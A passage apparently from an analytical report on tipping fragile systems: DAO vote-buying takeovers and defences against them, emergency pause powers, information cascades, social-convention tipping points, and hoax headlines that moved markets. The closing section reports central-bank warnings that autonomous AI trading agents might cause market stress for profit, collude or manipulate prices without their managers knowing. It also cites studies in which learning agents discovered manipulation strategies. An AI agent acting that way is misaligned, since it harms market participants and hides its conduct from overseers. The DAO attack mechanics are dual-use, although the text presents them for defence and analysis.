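In July 2024, a group led by a trader known as Humpy narrowly won a vote at Compound, a large lending protocol, to put 499,000 COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product that the group ran. Pahari and colleagues traced the votes to 29 accounts, which had received 563,790 tokens from four exchanges and another 118,089 in loans from Compound itself. Forum members thought the group held about 325,000, less than half the true number.

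Humpy's first two proposals failed, but fewer people voted against each new one. On the third, the group cast 82 per cent of the votes in favour during the last 34 minutes and won by fewer than 50,000 votes. At the same token price, its 682,191 votes were worth about $33 million, more than the amount the proposal would have moved. The group could still profit because it kept most of those tokens.

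Compound had no rule against last-minute voting, and nobody held a veto. BingX's *Attacker Spends $1,808 to Table Moonwell Governance Proposal Seeking Full Control* reports that Humpy ended the dispute by agreeing to a truce and returning the tokens. Compound then appointed someone with a veto.

### Cheap votes in 2026

BonkDAO's quorum was 1 per cent of all tokens, or 880 billion. On 30 June, the attacker submitted a proposal and presented it as a reform, though anyone could see that it included a transfer of the treasury. Over 4 and 5 July, a second account bought and borrowed 882 billion tokens. Only 0.7 billion voted against, so the cost of winning depended only on the quorum. The transaction that closed the vote also transferred the treasury, because BonkDAO had set its execution delay to zero and required no second approval. Rekt's *BonkDAO* reports that the voting account began selling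 tokens about an hour later, hours before BonkDAO made any statement, and sold $5.3 million worth, so the attacker may have ended up paying nothing for the votes.

Other takeovers that year were far cheaper. Faridi (2026) reports in *Ethereum Based DeFi Lending Protocol Term Finance Suffers Setback* that on 23 August an attacker took about $8.5 million from the lending platform Term Finance, mostly from its vaults. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026) puts the cost of the votes at about $951. On Neutron, a blockchain that its operators were winding down, an attacker spent $20,200 to gain control of two applications that held $9.5 million. White writes in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that the attacker took only $1.8 million because the people running Neutron and the larger Cosmos Hub paused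 both chains.

The votes cost so little compared with the money they controlled because most of that money belonged to customers. A lending platform's tokens can be almost worthless while its vaults hold millions of dollars in deposits. In the invented DAO, by contrast, the token holders own the treasury, so a rich treasury should support the token price.

In October, a last-minute vote gave an attacker control of Hifi Finance, and about $1 million in collateral was moved, according to EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026). Feichtinger and colleagues' figures from March 2024 had already shown that Hifi had no guardian and that three accounts each held more tokens than the total delegated. Members and attackers can therefore use public data to identify a weak DAO years in advance.

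### Is it an attack if the rules allow it?

The software at Build Finance and BonkDAO followed its rules exactly. Web3 is Going Just Great's *BuildFinance DAO project treasury drained after "hostile takeover"* reports that some people therefore questioned whether the Build Finance takeover was an "attack". The members had accepted published rules that let anyone buy votes, and they could have voted against the proposal. *Who Controls a DAO?* (2022) adds that the takeover is hard to call fraud because the buyer had made no promises to anyone. But it also points out that a manager who loots a company breaches a duty to its owners, and that the same would apply here if the law treated DAOs like companies.

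Feichtinger and colleagues consider a vote to pay out a DAO's treasury an attack if the proceeds don't go to all token holders, such as when a majority keeps the treasury for itself. DigixDAO's members voted to dissolve it and return its treasury to all holders in proportion to their holdings, so that was not an attack. Under the same test, someone may buy votes to break up a badly run DAO if all holders share the proceeds. At Yam Finance, tokens traded at $0.11 when each token's share of the treasury was worth $0.25, so a payout would have benefited every holder. Holders first approved a payout, but Yam's team then called for a new vote.

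The argument from consent is much weaker when the money belongs to customers who have no vote, as at Term Finance and on Neutron. It also fails when the proposer lied about the proposal's contents, as at Beanstalk. Compound is harder to judge, because Humpy's group openly presented its proposal as an investment that would earn the DAO a return.

### Making votes harder to get

A snapshot taken before voting starts rules out flash loans, because the borrower must repay the loan before the vote begins. Attackers then need their own money or collateral, and if they buy the tokens they risk a fall in the price. But an audit of one voting system found that its snapshot recorded balances from just before a proposal appeared, so only the proposer knew when to buy. The developers moved the snapshot to the start of voting, which can be days later, so that opponents can also prepare.

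Eleven of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied wait between one and seven days before voting starts, but eight start immediately or almost immediately. Snapshots also let someone buy tokens, vote and sell them before the result, avoiding the loss that the vote causes. Many DAOs therefore let anyone cancel a proposal if the proposer no longer holds the minimum number of tokens, but this helps only if someone does so. The first attacker at Indexed Finance, in November 2023, sold early, which opened the proposal to cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

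Time-weighted voting raises c by forcing voters to keep their tokens. At Curve, an exchange, holders lock tokens for up to four years, and their voting power depends on the amount and the time remaining. If the attacker in the invented example could not sell until the tokens were worthless, c would rise from $0.50 to $1 and a takeover would become unprofitable at 10 per cent opposition instead of 20. Feichtinger and colleagues' data show votes equal to 47 per cent of Curve's token supply, far above the average of 5 per cent. According to Wango and colleagues, the drawbacks are that newcomers have little say and long-standing holders can become entrenched. Locking also doesn't prevent bribery, and projects openly pay Curve's voters to direct rewards to them.

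A higher quorum raises n when turnout is low. In the example, a quorum of 2 million votes would make a takeover unprofitable however few people opposed it. But if holders normally vote with only 500,000 tokens, no honest proposal could pass either. Abracadabra, a DAO that wanted to close down, had this problem in October 2026. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the DAO passed the decision on its second attempt, after cutting the quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million, worth only about $26,000.

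A quorum's effect also depends on which votes count towards it. ENS DAO has the same quorum as BonkDAO, 1 per cent of all tokens, but does not count votes against a proposal towards it. If it did, opponents could help an attacker reach the quorum by voting no.

Some DAOs try to limit large holders by giving them less voting power per token. If votes equal the square root of tokens, a holder with 10,000 tokens in one account has 100 votes. But the same holder would have 1,000 votes after splitting the tokens evenly across 100 accounts, and 10,000 votes after splitting them across 10,000. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) analyses this problem, including the fees for splitting tokens and voting from each account. A rule like this can work if the DAO checks that each voter is a different person, but most DAOs let people join anonymously.

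Delegation can raise turnout, since one active representative can vote for hundreds of passive holders. However, *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) warns that delegation lets a few people make the decisions, which DAOs were supposed to avoid. Delegates may also be cheaper to bribe than owners, because they don't lose money when the tokens fall in value, although most have a public reputation to protect.

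### Delays and vetoes

Late votes like those at Compound work because opponents have no time to respond. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, and Lido allows only votes against a proposal on the last day. Pahari and colleagues found that the other 44 DAOs had no such protection. They think either rule would probably have defeated Humpy's third proposal.

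An execution delay gives customers time to withdraw their money after a vote, which reduces V. It also exposes the attacker to a longer fall in the token's price. Nine DAOs that vote on the blockchain had no execution delay, and the others waited between one and three days. But a delay alone does not protect the treasury, because members can't withdraw it individually unless the rules let dissenters leave with their share, as NounsDAO's do. Capping what one proposal can spend also reduces V.

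Members of Indexed Finance had time to respond to attacks but no veto. They narrowly defeated the first attacker in a vote, then proposed making the treasury permanently inaccessible to everyone to prevent another attempt. A second attacker arrived the next day with more votes, but had bought them too late to use against the members' proposal, which would also execute before any proposal the attacker made. The members could now leave the attacker with nothing to take, although they would lose everything too. The two sides negotiated, and the attacker withdrew for about $10,000.

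A veto is a less drastic solution. In the invented DAO, a guardian who stops nine takeovers out of ten lowers the expected value of V from $1 million to $100,000. That would deter an attacker facing only 5 per cent opposition, provided failed attempts also cost the attacker money. Pahari and colleagues studied ten attempts in which attackers acquired tokens. Five failed, and they report that trusted people could veto or refuse to certify the proposal in each of those five. The sample is small, and a veto works only if its holder is paying attention. At Yuan Finance, someone with 4 per cent of the tokens took over in 2021 although the developers had a veto, but the developers stopped later attempts.

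In March 2026, an attacker spent about $1,800 on votes at Moonwell, a lending platform, and met the quorum for a proposal in about 11 minutes. Batycka's *Moonwell hit by governance attack* reports that $1.08 million in assets was at risk. Most later votes opposed the proposal, and Moonwell also had a group that could veto it in an emergency.

Guardians and voters both need someone to raise the alarm. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) describes a similar proposal earlier that year at hyUSD, a dormant product of the Reserve protocol. A monitoring system sent an alert as soon as the proposal appeared, token holders mobilized against it, and the attacker gave up within 24 hours. Hypernative sells that system, so it has an interest in this account. The alert was useful only because hyUSD's rules left time to respond. BonkDAO's members also had time to respond, with six days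 available, but nobody raised the alarm.

Pahari and colleagues list seven DAOs that had no protection against late votes or malicious proposals and whose tokens gave any buyer immediate voting power: Uniswap, Radicle, Gitcoin, Silo, Ampleforth, Hop and Cryptex. These flaws make a takeover possible, but not necessarily profitable. Uniswap's treasury held only its own tokens in 2024, and a successful theft would probably have lowered their price. Ampleforth was a much better target because it had large holdings of other assets.

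### How well emergency powers have worked

Many protocols also have a circuit breaker, a rule or power that pauses activity when a threshold is crossed. Others let someone freeze a suspect account. The most detailed evidence on these powers is in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, for which Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They excluded 10 systemic collapses, such as TerraUSD's, which together accounted for $61.8 billion, and 94 other incidents in which no pause could have helped. That left 601 incidents, worth $9.6 billion, in which someone could in theory have intervened.

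Someone intervened in 130 of these incidents, or 22 per cent. Those 130 accounted for $7.5 billion, or 78 per cent of the money, so people mostly intervened in the largest cases. Fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80 per cent of all losses, so emergency powers are valuable mainly for rare disasters. Elem and Talmon also say that the losses follow a power law, but the test result they report would normally count against an exact power law.

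For 52 interventions, they could verify the timing, the outcome and who had acted.

| Who could act | Cases | Usual time to contain the damage | Average success | Value protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few holders of special keys | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% | $0.55 billion |
| An appointed committee | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54% | $0.88 billion |
| A community vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% | $0.17 billion |

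The success score seems to be the share of the money that was saved. For the theft from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, the score is 73 per cent, and Sui's operators froze $162 million of the $220 million stolen.

The averages overstate how well the typical intervention worked, because a few interventions saved nearly everything while many came too late. The median success was 26 per cent for actions against a single account or function, and 10 per cent for pauses of a whole protocol or blockchain. After a theft in November 2025, Sonic Labs froze the suspected accounts within two hours, but the attacker still got away with 78.5 per cent of the money, having authorized another account to move it.

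The high score for community votes is misleading too. In two of the five cases, others had already frozen the money and the vote only decided what to do with it. Elem and Talmon think that committees offer the best compromise, but nine cases are too few to tell whether committees performed better than key holders or just faced easier problems. The data support the claim about speed more strongly. They also suggest that narrow interventions work at least as well as broad ones, with a median time of 90 minutes for narrow interventions and 114 for broad ones. That favours freezing one account over stopping a whole blockchain, which disrupts everyone who uses it.

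Elem and Talmon also give a formula for choosing between these arrangements. The expected cost is the cost of having to trust whoever holds the power, plus the probability of each kind of attack multiplied by the damage until containment and the disruption from intervening. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year of an attack that drains $1 million an hour. The expected loss is $50,000 a year if key holders stop it in 30 minutes, and $125,000 if a committee takes 75 minutes. The committee is the better choice if members would pay more than $75,000 a year to avoid trusting a few key holders. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that nobody can measure that preference precisely in practice.

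Most of these incidents involved faulty code or stolen access rather than purchased votes, so not all of their lessons apply to vote takeovers. A pause after 30 minutes would not have saved Beanstalk, which lost everything in one transaction. But if a passed proposal must wait two days before it can move any money, even a slow committee has time to cancel it. A delay can therefore protect a DAO against vote takeovers without giving anyone the power to act within minutes.

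### The case against a power to pause

One objection to giving guardians the power to overrule a DAO's members is that the DAO is then no longer decentralized. At Venus in 2021, a proposal to hand control to a new group won a majority after its author promised supporters $29 million in tokens. The developers cancelled it. This probably saved the treasury, but it also showed that the developers could reject any decision they disliked. People who hold this power may keep it after the emergency. According to a survey that Elem and Talmon cite, 16 of 166 blockchains could already freeze users' money, and another 19 could add that ability with small changes.

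Attackers also have reason to steal this power. In October 2024, attackers took about $50 million from Radiant Capital by compromising the devices of people who held its keys. MakerDAO once let token holders shut down the system in an emergency, but its successor, Sky, dropped the mechanism, partly because someone could have triggered it maliciously.

Guardians can be much less dangerous if their powers are narrow. Someone who steals a key that can only cancel proposals can paralyse a DAO but can't take its money. A key that can move funds or replace the software is much more valuable to a thief. DAOs can also publish every use of a guardian's power, require several people to approve it, and make guardians seek a new mandate regularly. After StakeWise's emergency group recovered $20.7 million in November 2025, its team started a vote to give up the power it had used.

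Letting the power expire automatically is riskier. Balancer, an exchange, had set time limits on its team's power to pause trading pools. When attackers exploited a flaw in November 2025, the team could pause newer pools but not older ones, whose time limits had passed. Elem and Talmon recommend that such powers expire only after the software has passed agreed security checks.

They also tried to measure whether communities accept intervention by scoring the tone of 271 online posts from −1 to +1. The average was 0.028, which they interpreted as a tendency to accept it. The scores came from software that rates the words in about 20 posts per case, so an average this close to zero is better read as no clear view either way.

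The objection also depends on the members having been in control before. In three of the DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, a single delegate held most of the delegated votes. Where few people vote and tokens are cheap, anyone willing to buy enough tokens can take control of a DAO that has no guardian. Castro (2026), in *Exploit or Just Lax Governance?*, reports that several large DAOs have already moved towards more centralized structures. In a DAO that holds customers' deposits, a publicly identified committee that can delay or cancel proposals, but not spend anything, has less power than an anonymous buyer can acquire for $951.

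## Starting an information cascade with a few false signals

In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own information, so an attacker may only need to fake the first choice or two to mislead everyone who comes later. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (2025) gives two old examples: people paid to applaud at the theatre, and a seller's accomplices who place fake bids at an auction. Both rely on an audience that treats other people's choices as evidence.

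### One false choice at the start

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a queue of people who decide in turn whether to adopt something, such as a new crop. The crop is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability p, and sees everyone's earlier choices but not their signals. People flip a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced.

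Suppose p is 0.6 and the crop is good. The first person follows their own signal. The second makes the same choice if their signal agrees with it, and otherwise flips a coin. If the first two choices match, the third person copies them even with a contrary signal, because two choices outweigh one signal. The fourth person therefore learns nothing new from the third choice and also copies, as does everyone after that. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

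The first two people both choose correctly with a probability of 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 0.48. They both choose wrongly with a probability of 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2) = 0.28. In the remaining cases they disagree, which only restarts the process, so the chance that the crowd settles on the wrong choice is

0.28/(0.48 + 0.28) ≈ 0.37

If 101 people with signals of the same accuracy voted without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. The group has enough information to choose well, but people who copy others don't reveal their own signals.

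Now suppose that an attacker makes the first choice, a wrong one, and the others take it as sincere. The second person makes the same choice with a probability of 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.7, which starts a wrong cascade. Otherwise the process restarts, with the usual 37 per cent chance of going wrong:

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.37 ≈ 0.81

Two false choices at the start make the wrong outcome certain. A single false choice does less damage if it comes second than if it comes first. It does none after a cascade has started, because the model assumes that people disregard anyone who departs from an established pattern. The table shows the same calculation for better-informed crowds.

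| How often each private signal is right | Crowd goes wrong without interference | With a false first choice | With a false second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 81% | 62% |
| 70% | 25% | 74% | 47% |
| 80% | 14% | 66% | 31% |
| 90% | 6% | 58% | 15% |

Good private information gives surprisingly little protection against a false first choice. But these figures depend partly on the assumption that undecided people flip a coin. If they followed their own signals instead, a crowd whose signals are right 60 per cent of the time would go wrong 31 per cent of the time without interference and 58 per cent after a false first choice. Slight suspicion of the first choice has a similar effect, because the second person then trusts their own signal when it conflicts with that choice.

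An attacker who poses as an expert can start a cascade with one false signal. If people believe that the first person is even slightly better informed than they are, the second person ignores their own signal and copies the first, and so does everyone after them. Small traders in the currency game likewise copy a well-informed large trader who attacks in public.

### Why one credible fact can undo a cascade

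The evidence behind a cascade does not grow as more people join it. If each person's private signal is right 60 per cent of the time, the odds that the first choice is right are 1.5 to 1. A matching second choice raises the odds only to about 1.7 to 1, because it may have been a coin flip. The thousandth person in the queue should therefore give the crowd a 63 per cent chance of being right, the same as the third person did.

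A public fact only has to overcome this small margin. If such facts are right more than 53 per cent of the time, people whose private signals contradict the crowd follow those signals again, and later people can learn from their choices. If the facts are right more than 72 per cent of the time, even people whose signals support the crowd switch at once.

Unlike in a bank run, nobody in a pure cascade gains by conforming. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that conformity becomes more robust as it spreads if people are rewarded for conforming or punished for deviating, but not if they are only inferring from what others do.

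They also calculate how much a regular supply of public information helps. When private signals are right 75 per cent of the time, a crowd settles on the right choice 81 per cent of the time without any public information. An average of ten public signals per 1,000 people, each as reliable as a private one, raises this to 98 per cent.

An announcement based on weak evidence can leave some people worse off if it comes before anyone has chosen, because it makes the early choices less informative. Because cascades are fragile, an attacker can also break a correct one with a false report that people believe, as easily as a true report can break a wrong one.

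### Copying in the laboratory and online

Anderson and Holt tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Students in groups of six guessed which of two urns the experimenters were using. The urns held two kinds of ball, with one kind making up two thirds of the first urn and the other kind two thirds of the second. Each student privately saw one ball and then announced a guess to the group, earning $2 if it was right. Cascades formed in about 70 per cent of the rounds in which the earlier guesses made one possible, and some led students to choose the wrong urn.

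In experiments with queues longer than six people, wrong cascades often break because people tend to give their own signals more weight than they would in the model. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* argues that people who resist the crowd can put the better option back in the lead.

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to know whether something is popular because people copied one another or because it is good. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) separated these causes by running the same market several times. They offered 48 unknown songs to 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest joined one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier members of their world had downloaded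 each song.

In all eight worlds, downloads were spread more unequally across songs than they were among people who chose independently. Success also became less predictable, because different songs became hits in different worlds. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Inequality and unpredictability were both greater when the site ranked songs by downloads than when it displayed them in random order.

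Salganik and Watts later ran an experiment closer to an attack, in which they falsified the counts by reversing the songs' order of popularity. Most songs' false popularity or unpopularity became real over time. The very best songs eventually recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

These results support hiding counts, or at least not ranking by them. But permanently hidden counts don't help later users find good songs, so Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest revealing the early choices only after a certain number of people have decided. If the first 21 people chose without seeing each other's choices, and each had a signal that was right 60 per cent of the time, the majority would be wrong 17 per cent of the time. One false choice among the 21 would raise this to 24 per cent, compared with 81 per cent when the false choice comes first in a visible queue. An attacker could still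 plant many false choices, but would need more of them if the hidden group were larger.

Over five months, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor studied 101,281 comments on a news site and randomly gave some of them a single false up-vote or down-vote when they appeared. According to MIT News, a false up-vote made the next viewer 32 per cent more likely to vote the comment up and raised final ratings by 25 per cent on average. Taylor explains in the 2013 *Science* paper on social influence bias that ratings therefore depend partly on the order in which votes arrive.

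False down-votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted some further down-votes, but other users corrected them with even more up-votes. Inflated praise is therefore a greater danger than false criticism, at least on this site. Watts, who was not involved in the study, wondered whether this difference was specific to a site whose users generally liked to vote things up. Positive herding appeared in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, technology or general news.

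### When a committed minority tips a group

People may also keep copying each other because they need to coordinate, as when they use the same word for something. A correction does not help here, because the copying does not depend on a false belief. A minority can still change the convention by refusing to follow it, if the minority reaches a critical mass. This is the share of a group that must adopt a behaviour before the rest follow.

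Earlier theories and observations had put the share of people needed to overturn a convention between 10 and 40 per cent. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured this share among 194 participants in ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, the researchers paired participants at random, and both partners tried to give the same name to a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

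Confederates failed every time they made up 21 per cent of a group or less. On average, only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In all five groups where confederates made up at least 25 per cent, most of the others switched. In one pair of trials, one more confederate made the difference between failure and success.

The experiment shows that a tipping point can exist, but not that the threshold is always 25 per cent. It included only ten groups, and in Centola and colleagues' model, chance can move the threshold between about 20 and 30 per cent in groups this small. The threshold in the model also rises when people have longer memories, because they pick whichever name has worked best in their recent encounters. People can also be emotionally attached to real conventions in a way that they aren't to the name of a face.

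A quarter of a group is far more than the one or two false choices that can start a cascade. In a group of 24 it means six people, but in an online community of a million it means 250,000 accounts that stick to their role until the group tips. Governments sometimes pay for such efforts. Centola and colleagues mention the "50 Cent Party", people who reportedly receive incentives from the Chinese government to steer online discussions towards national pride and away from grievances. AI-run fake accounts could make a large minority cheaper to create, and a committed minority can also tip a group of AI models.

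### Why most attempts die out

Unlike people in the queue, who see everyone's choices, people mostly see the choices of their own contacts, which limits how far a false signal can travel. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) assumes that each person adopts a behaviour once a certain fraction of their contacts have done so.

Suppose that everyone adopts once at least 18 per cent of their contacts have. Someone with five contacts adopts as soon as one of them does, since one in five is 20 per cent, but someone with six contacts waits for two. People with five contacts or fewer are therefore "vulnerable" to a single adopter. A lone adopter can start a large cascade only if vulnerable people are connected to one another across the network.

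To check whether they are, follow a random link to a person and count the other links along which that person could pass the behaviour on. Count zero if the person is not vulnerable. The average is

g = (1/z) × Σ k(k − 1)pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of people with k contacts, z is the average number of contacts, and the sum covers only vulnerable people, who have at most five contacts. Large cascades become possible when g exceeds one, the same condition as for the squealing microphone. In a random network with an average of four contacts per person, g is about 1.7. With an average of eight, it falls to 0.3, because each contact has less influence and so few people respond to just one.

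Even when g exceeds one, most attempts fail. Watts ran 1,000 trials with about six contacts per person, close to the upper limit for cascades. Only one produced a large cascade, which spread through the entire network. Nothing about the initial adopter would have let an observer identify it beforehand. Such a system can look completely stable for a long time because almost every shock dies out within a few steps.

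An attacker who faces odds of one in 1,000 needs about 700 independent attempts for an even chance of success, so the resources each attempt takes are crucial. Starting with the best-connected person helps in sparse networks and in those where a few people have far more contacts than the rest, but it helps much less in dense networks where most people have similar numbers of contacts. A large group of initial adopters can tip networks that a single one can't, but larger networks require larger groups. Watts acknowledges that random networks are not very realistic and that there was too little data on real cascades to tell which kind of network they resemble.

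The model also shows how friction on sharing could work. Suppose an extra step makes people slightly more reluctant, so that they adopt only when 21 per cent of their contacts have, instead of 18. People with five contacts then no longer adopt when just one contact has. In the network with an average of four contacts, g falls from 1.7 to 0.95, and a lone adopter can no longer start a large cascade. But reducing the number of contacts can backfire. Cutting the average from eight to four raises g from 0.3 to 1.7, because each remaining contact has more influence.

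In 2020, WhatsApp stopped users from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times. The company reported that the spread of such messages fell by 70 per cent. This is good evidence that making messages harder to forward slows their spread, but the limit applied to true and false messages alike, so it could also slow a correction.

### Two false headlines

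On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency that other media and traders trust. At 1:07 p.m. in New York, they falsely reported that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Nearly all American markets fell within three minutes, according to Reuters' *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The Dow Jones index of large companies dropped from 14,697 to 14,554, about 1 per cent (MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013)). KQED (2013) cites an estimate that the 71-character message temporarily reduced the value of the S&P 500, a broader index, by $136.5 billion.

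Markets returned to normal after about five minutes (GlobalPost's *Dow plunges after AP Twitter account hacked* (2016)). AP staff announced the hack within ten minutes. Twitter suspended the account only after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets (ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013)). Prices had recovered by then, so the suspension can't explain the rebound. Denials probably helped more, and traders could also check AP's own news wire, which never carried the story (DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*). By 1:45 p.m., the Dow was firmly up for the day (WYSU's *AP Twitter Account Hacked, Tweet About Obama Shakes Market* (2013)).

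The false report was deliberate, but its sender may not have intended the market to fall. In 2016, the U.S. Department of Justice unsealed charges alleging that a member of the Syrian Electronic Army had sent the report. The group said it hacked in support of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad.

The second false headline caused a much larger move in the opposite direction. On the morning of 7 April 2025, share prices were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. At about 8:30 a.m., a television interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, about a 90-day pause in the tariffs, and he was noncommittal. At about 10:11 a.m., an account on X posted that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. A much larger account repeated this two minutes later. The business channel CNBC then put it on screen, and Reuters published it at about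 10:19, citing CNBC.

The S&P 500 swung from a loss of 4.7 per cent on the day to a gain of 3.4 per cent. Soon after 10:30, the White House called the report "fake news". The index lost most of what it had gained from the report and ended the day 0.2 per cent down. Nobody has shown that anyone invented the headline on purpose, and it may have begun as a misreading of the interview.

The story's spread looks like an information cascade among news outlets. CNBC later admitted that it had aired unconfirmed information while trying to explain the market's movements, and Reuters relied on CNBC. The later reports made the story look better supported but added no evidence to the first post. The story was also plausible, and two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause that excluded China. The S&P 500 rose 9.5 per cent.

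Both moves reversed because the White House could quickly and credibly deny the report, and because the false belief had done no lasting damage. A brief fall of 1 per cent forces few investors to sell and does not make the companies in an index less valuable. DSB's savers, by contrast, kept withdrawing despite the Dutch central bank's reassurance, because the bank really was weak and other savers might still withdraw their money first.

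A fast correction therefore works best against a claim that someone can disprove outright, but it comes too late for people who have already traded. Anyone who sold at the bottom in 2013 had to pay more to buy the same shares back minutes later, and anyone who had bet on a fall in advance could have taken a profit before the denial.

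## What AI agents could add as attackers

The false headline of April 2025 moved share prices for a few minutes, and its author may not have meant to move them. Two days later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned of a more persistent risk from more autonomous trading models. These models might learn that they make more money when markets are under stress and then, without being told to, take steps to make stress more likely. The Bank also warned that they might collude or manipulate prices without their human managers intending it or knowing about it.

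A model like this would be an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as trades, transfers or posts with little human direction. Few financial firms used such agents at the time. In a survey that the Bank cites, 55 per cent of firms' uses of AI involved some autonomous decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter from a deputy governor of the Bank to a parliamentary committee, states that by April 2026 firms had still not adopted advanced AI in a way that would endanger the whole system. Breeden's *Agents of change* (2026), a speech from that June, reports that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

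The Bank of England is also working with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's Bundesbank on BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a simulation that will put language models in charge of portfolios in an artificial market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. It aims to learn when the models all make the same choice at once. Because the project studies accidental herding, it may not test the warning about models that cause stress for profit.

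To tip a system, a human or AI attacker has to find a fragile target, judge how near it is to its threshold, choose when to act, coordinate many small actions and profit from the result. AI could help with each of these steps, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Finding a fragile target

An organization's weakness is often public long before an attack, as it was at Hifi Finance. But to find such a target, an attacker has to read the rules and accounts of many organizations, most of which turn out to be sound or not worth robbing. AI lets an attacker do that reading with little effort.

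The closest evidence comes from computer security. Breeden cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which described a step change in AI agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Breeden also says AI is uncovering many software flaws that firms now have to fix. A DAO's voting rules are also software, and anyone can inspect them, so agents' skill at finding and exploiting software flaws may carry over fairly directly to attacks on DAOs.

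It carries over less well to banks, whose loan books and depositors outsiders can't inspect in the same way. Breeden suggests that central banks could use AI to build a "digital twin" of the financial system and simulate how things might go wrong. An attacker would also want such a model, but would have to build it without the confidential data central banks collect.

### Judging the distance to the threshold

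An attacker who has found a weak target still has to estimate how hard to push. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) shows how difficult that is, even in a market much simpler than a real one. The paper's simulated market has a flaw that makes manipulation profitable, so the objection that pushing a price and then trading back earns nothing does not apply to it.

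Suppose that a trade of v shares moves the price by √v and takes place at the average of the prices before and after it. A trader who buys four shares one at a time pushes the price from 100 to 104 and pays 408 in total. Selling all four at once lowers the price by only 2, so the shares sell for 103 each, or 412 in total, and the trader makes a profit of 4. If every share moved the price by 1 instead, the sale would push the price back to 100 and bring in only 408.

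A manipulator needs to know how price impact grows with the size of a trade. In Tsaknaki and colleagues' market, it grows with the trade's size to the power of 0.1. When they estimated this exponent from 500 simulated orders, with prices as volatile as Microsoft's shares in April 2018, they got 0.99, with a standard error of 1.88. With 5,000 orders, they got 0.26, with a standard error of 0.61. Both estimates started from the correct equation, an advantage no real trader has.

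A learning agent can skip estimating the parameters and look for a profitable strategy by trial and error. Tsaknaki and colleagues trained one for 500 rounds of 21 steps each. It could observe only the time, the price and its own holdings. It learned to buy throughout the first 20 steps and sell everything in the last. When prices were moderately noisy, it made more money than the method that estimated the parameters first.

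However, the study's design left the agent with less to discover than a manipulator would have in a real market. The rules forced the agent to end each round with no shares, and the formula that scored each trade favoured buying. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign in that formula, the agent sold first instead.

At Microsoft's volatility, none of the methods made a statistically significant profit, not even the best strategy a computer could find with full knowledge of the market. This is because profits vary so much by chance. In the equations, the random variation in one round trip is more than 100 times the average profit for the best strategy that uses only two trading speeds. A manipulator would therefore need tens of thousands of round trips to tell success from luck, which would give other traders and regulators plenty of time to notice.

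Crises are even harder for a model to learn about, because there are few past examples to train on. This shortage would limit a model used to profit from tipping a market, just as it limits the statistical prediction of cascades. The Bank of England notes that neural networks need a lot of good data and can behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those in their training.

### Choosing the moment

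Opportunities to tip a system can be brief, like the gap before Binance's new collateral rules took effect. A program can monitor many systems for these opportunities at all hours.

It is less clear that an AI agent would time an attack better than a person. Attackers timed their moves skillfully long before they had AI. For example, speculators raised their money before attacking Hong Kong's currency peg. The very small pushes in Nishikawa and Ott's simulations depended on an accurate model of the system, which constant monitoring does not provide. AI would probably help more by letting one attacker wait for an opening in hundreds of places at once.

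### Learning to mislead other traders

Programs have become less dependent on people to show them how to manipulate a market. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) modelled spoofing, which means creating a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. They gave a learning program spoofing as one of its available actions and used the program to find out when spoofing would be profitable. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Mizuta in which a program found for itself that it could buy, attract traders who follow trends, and sell to them at a higher price.

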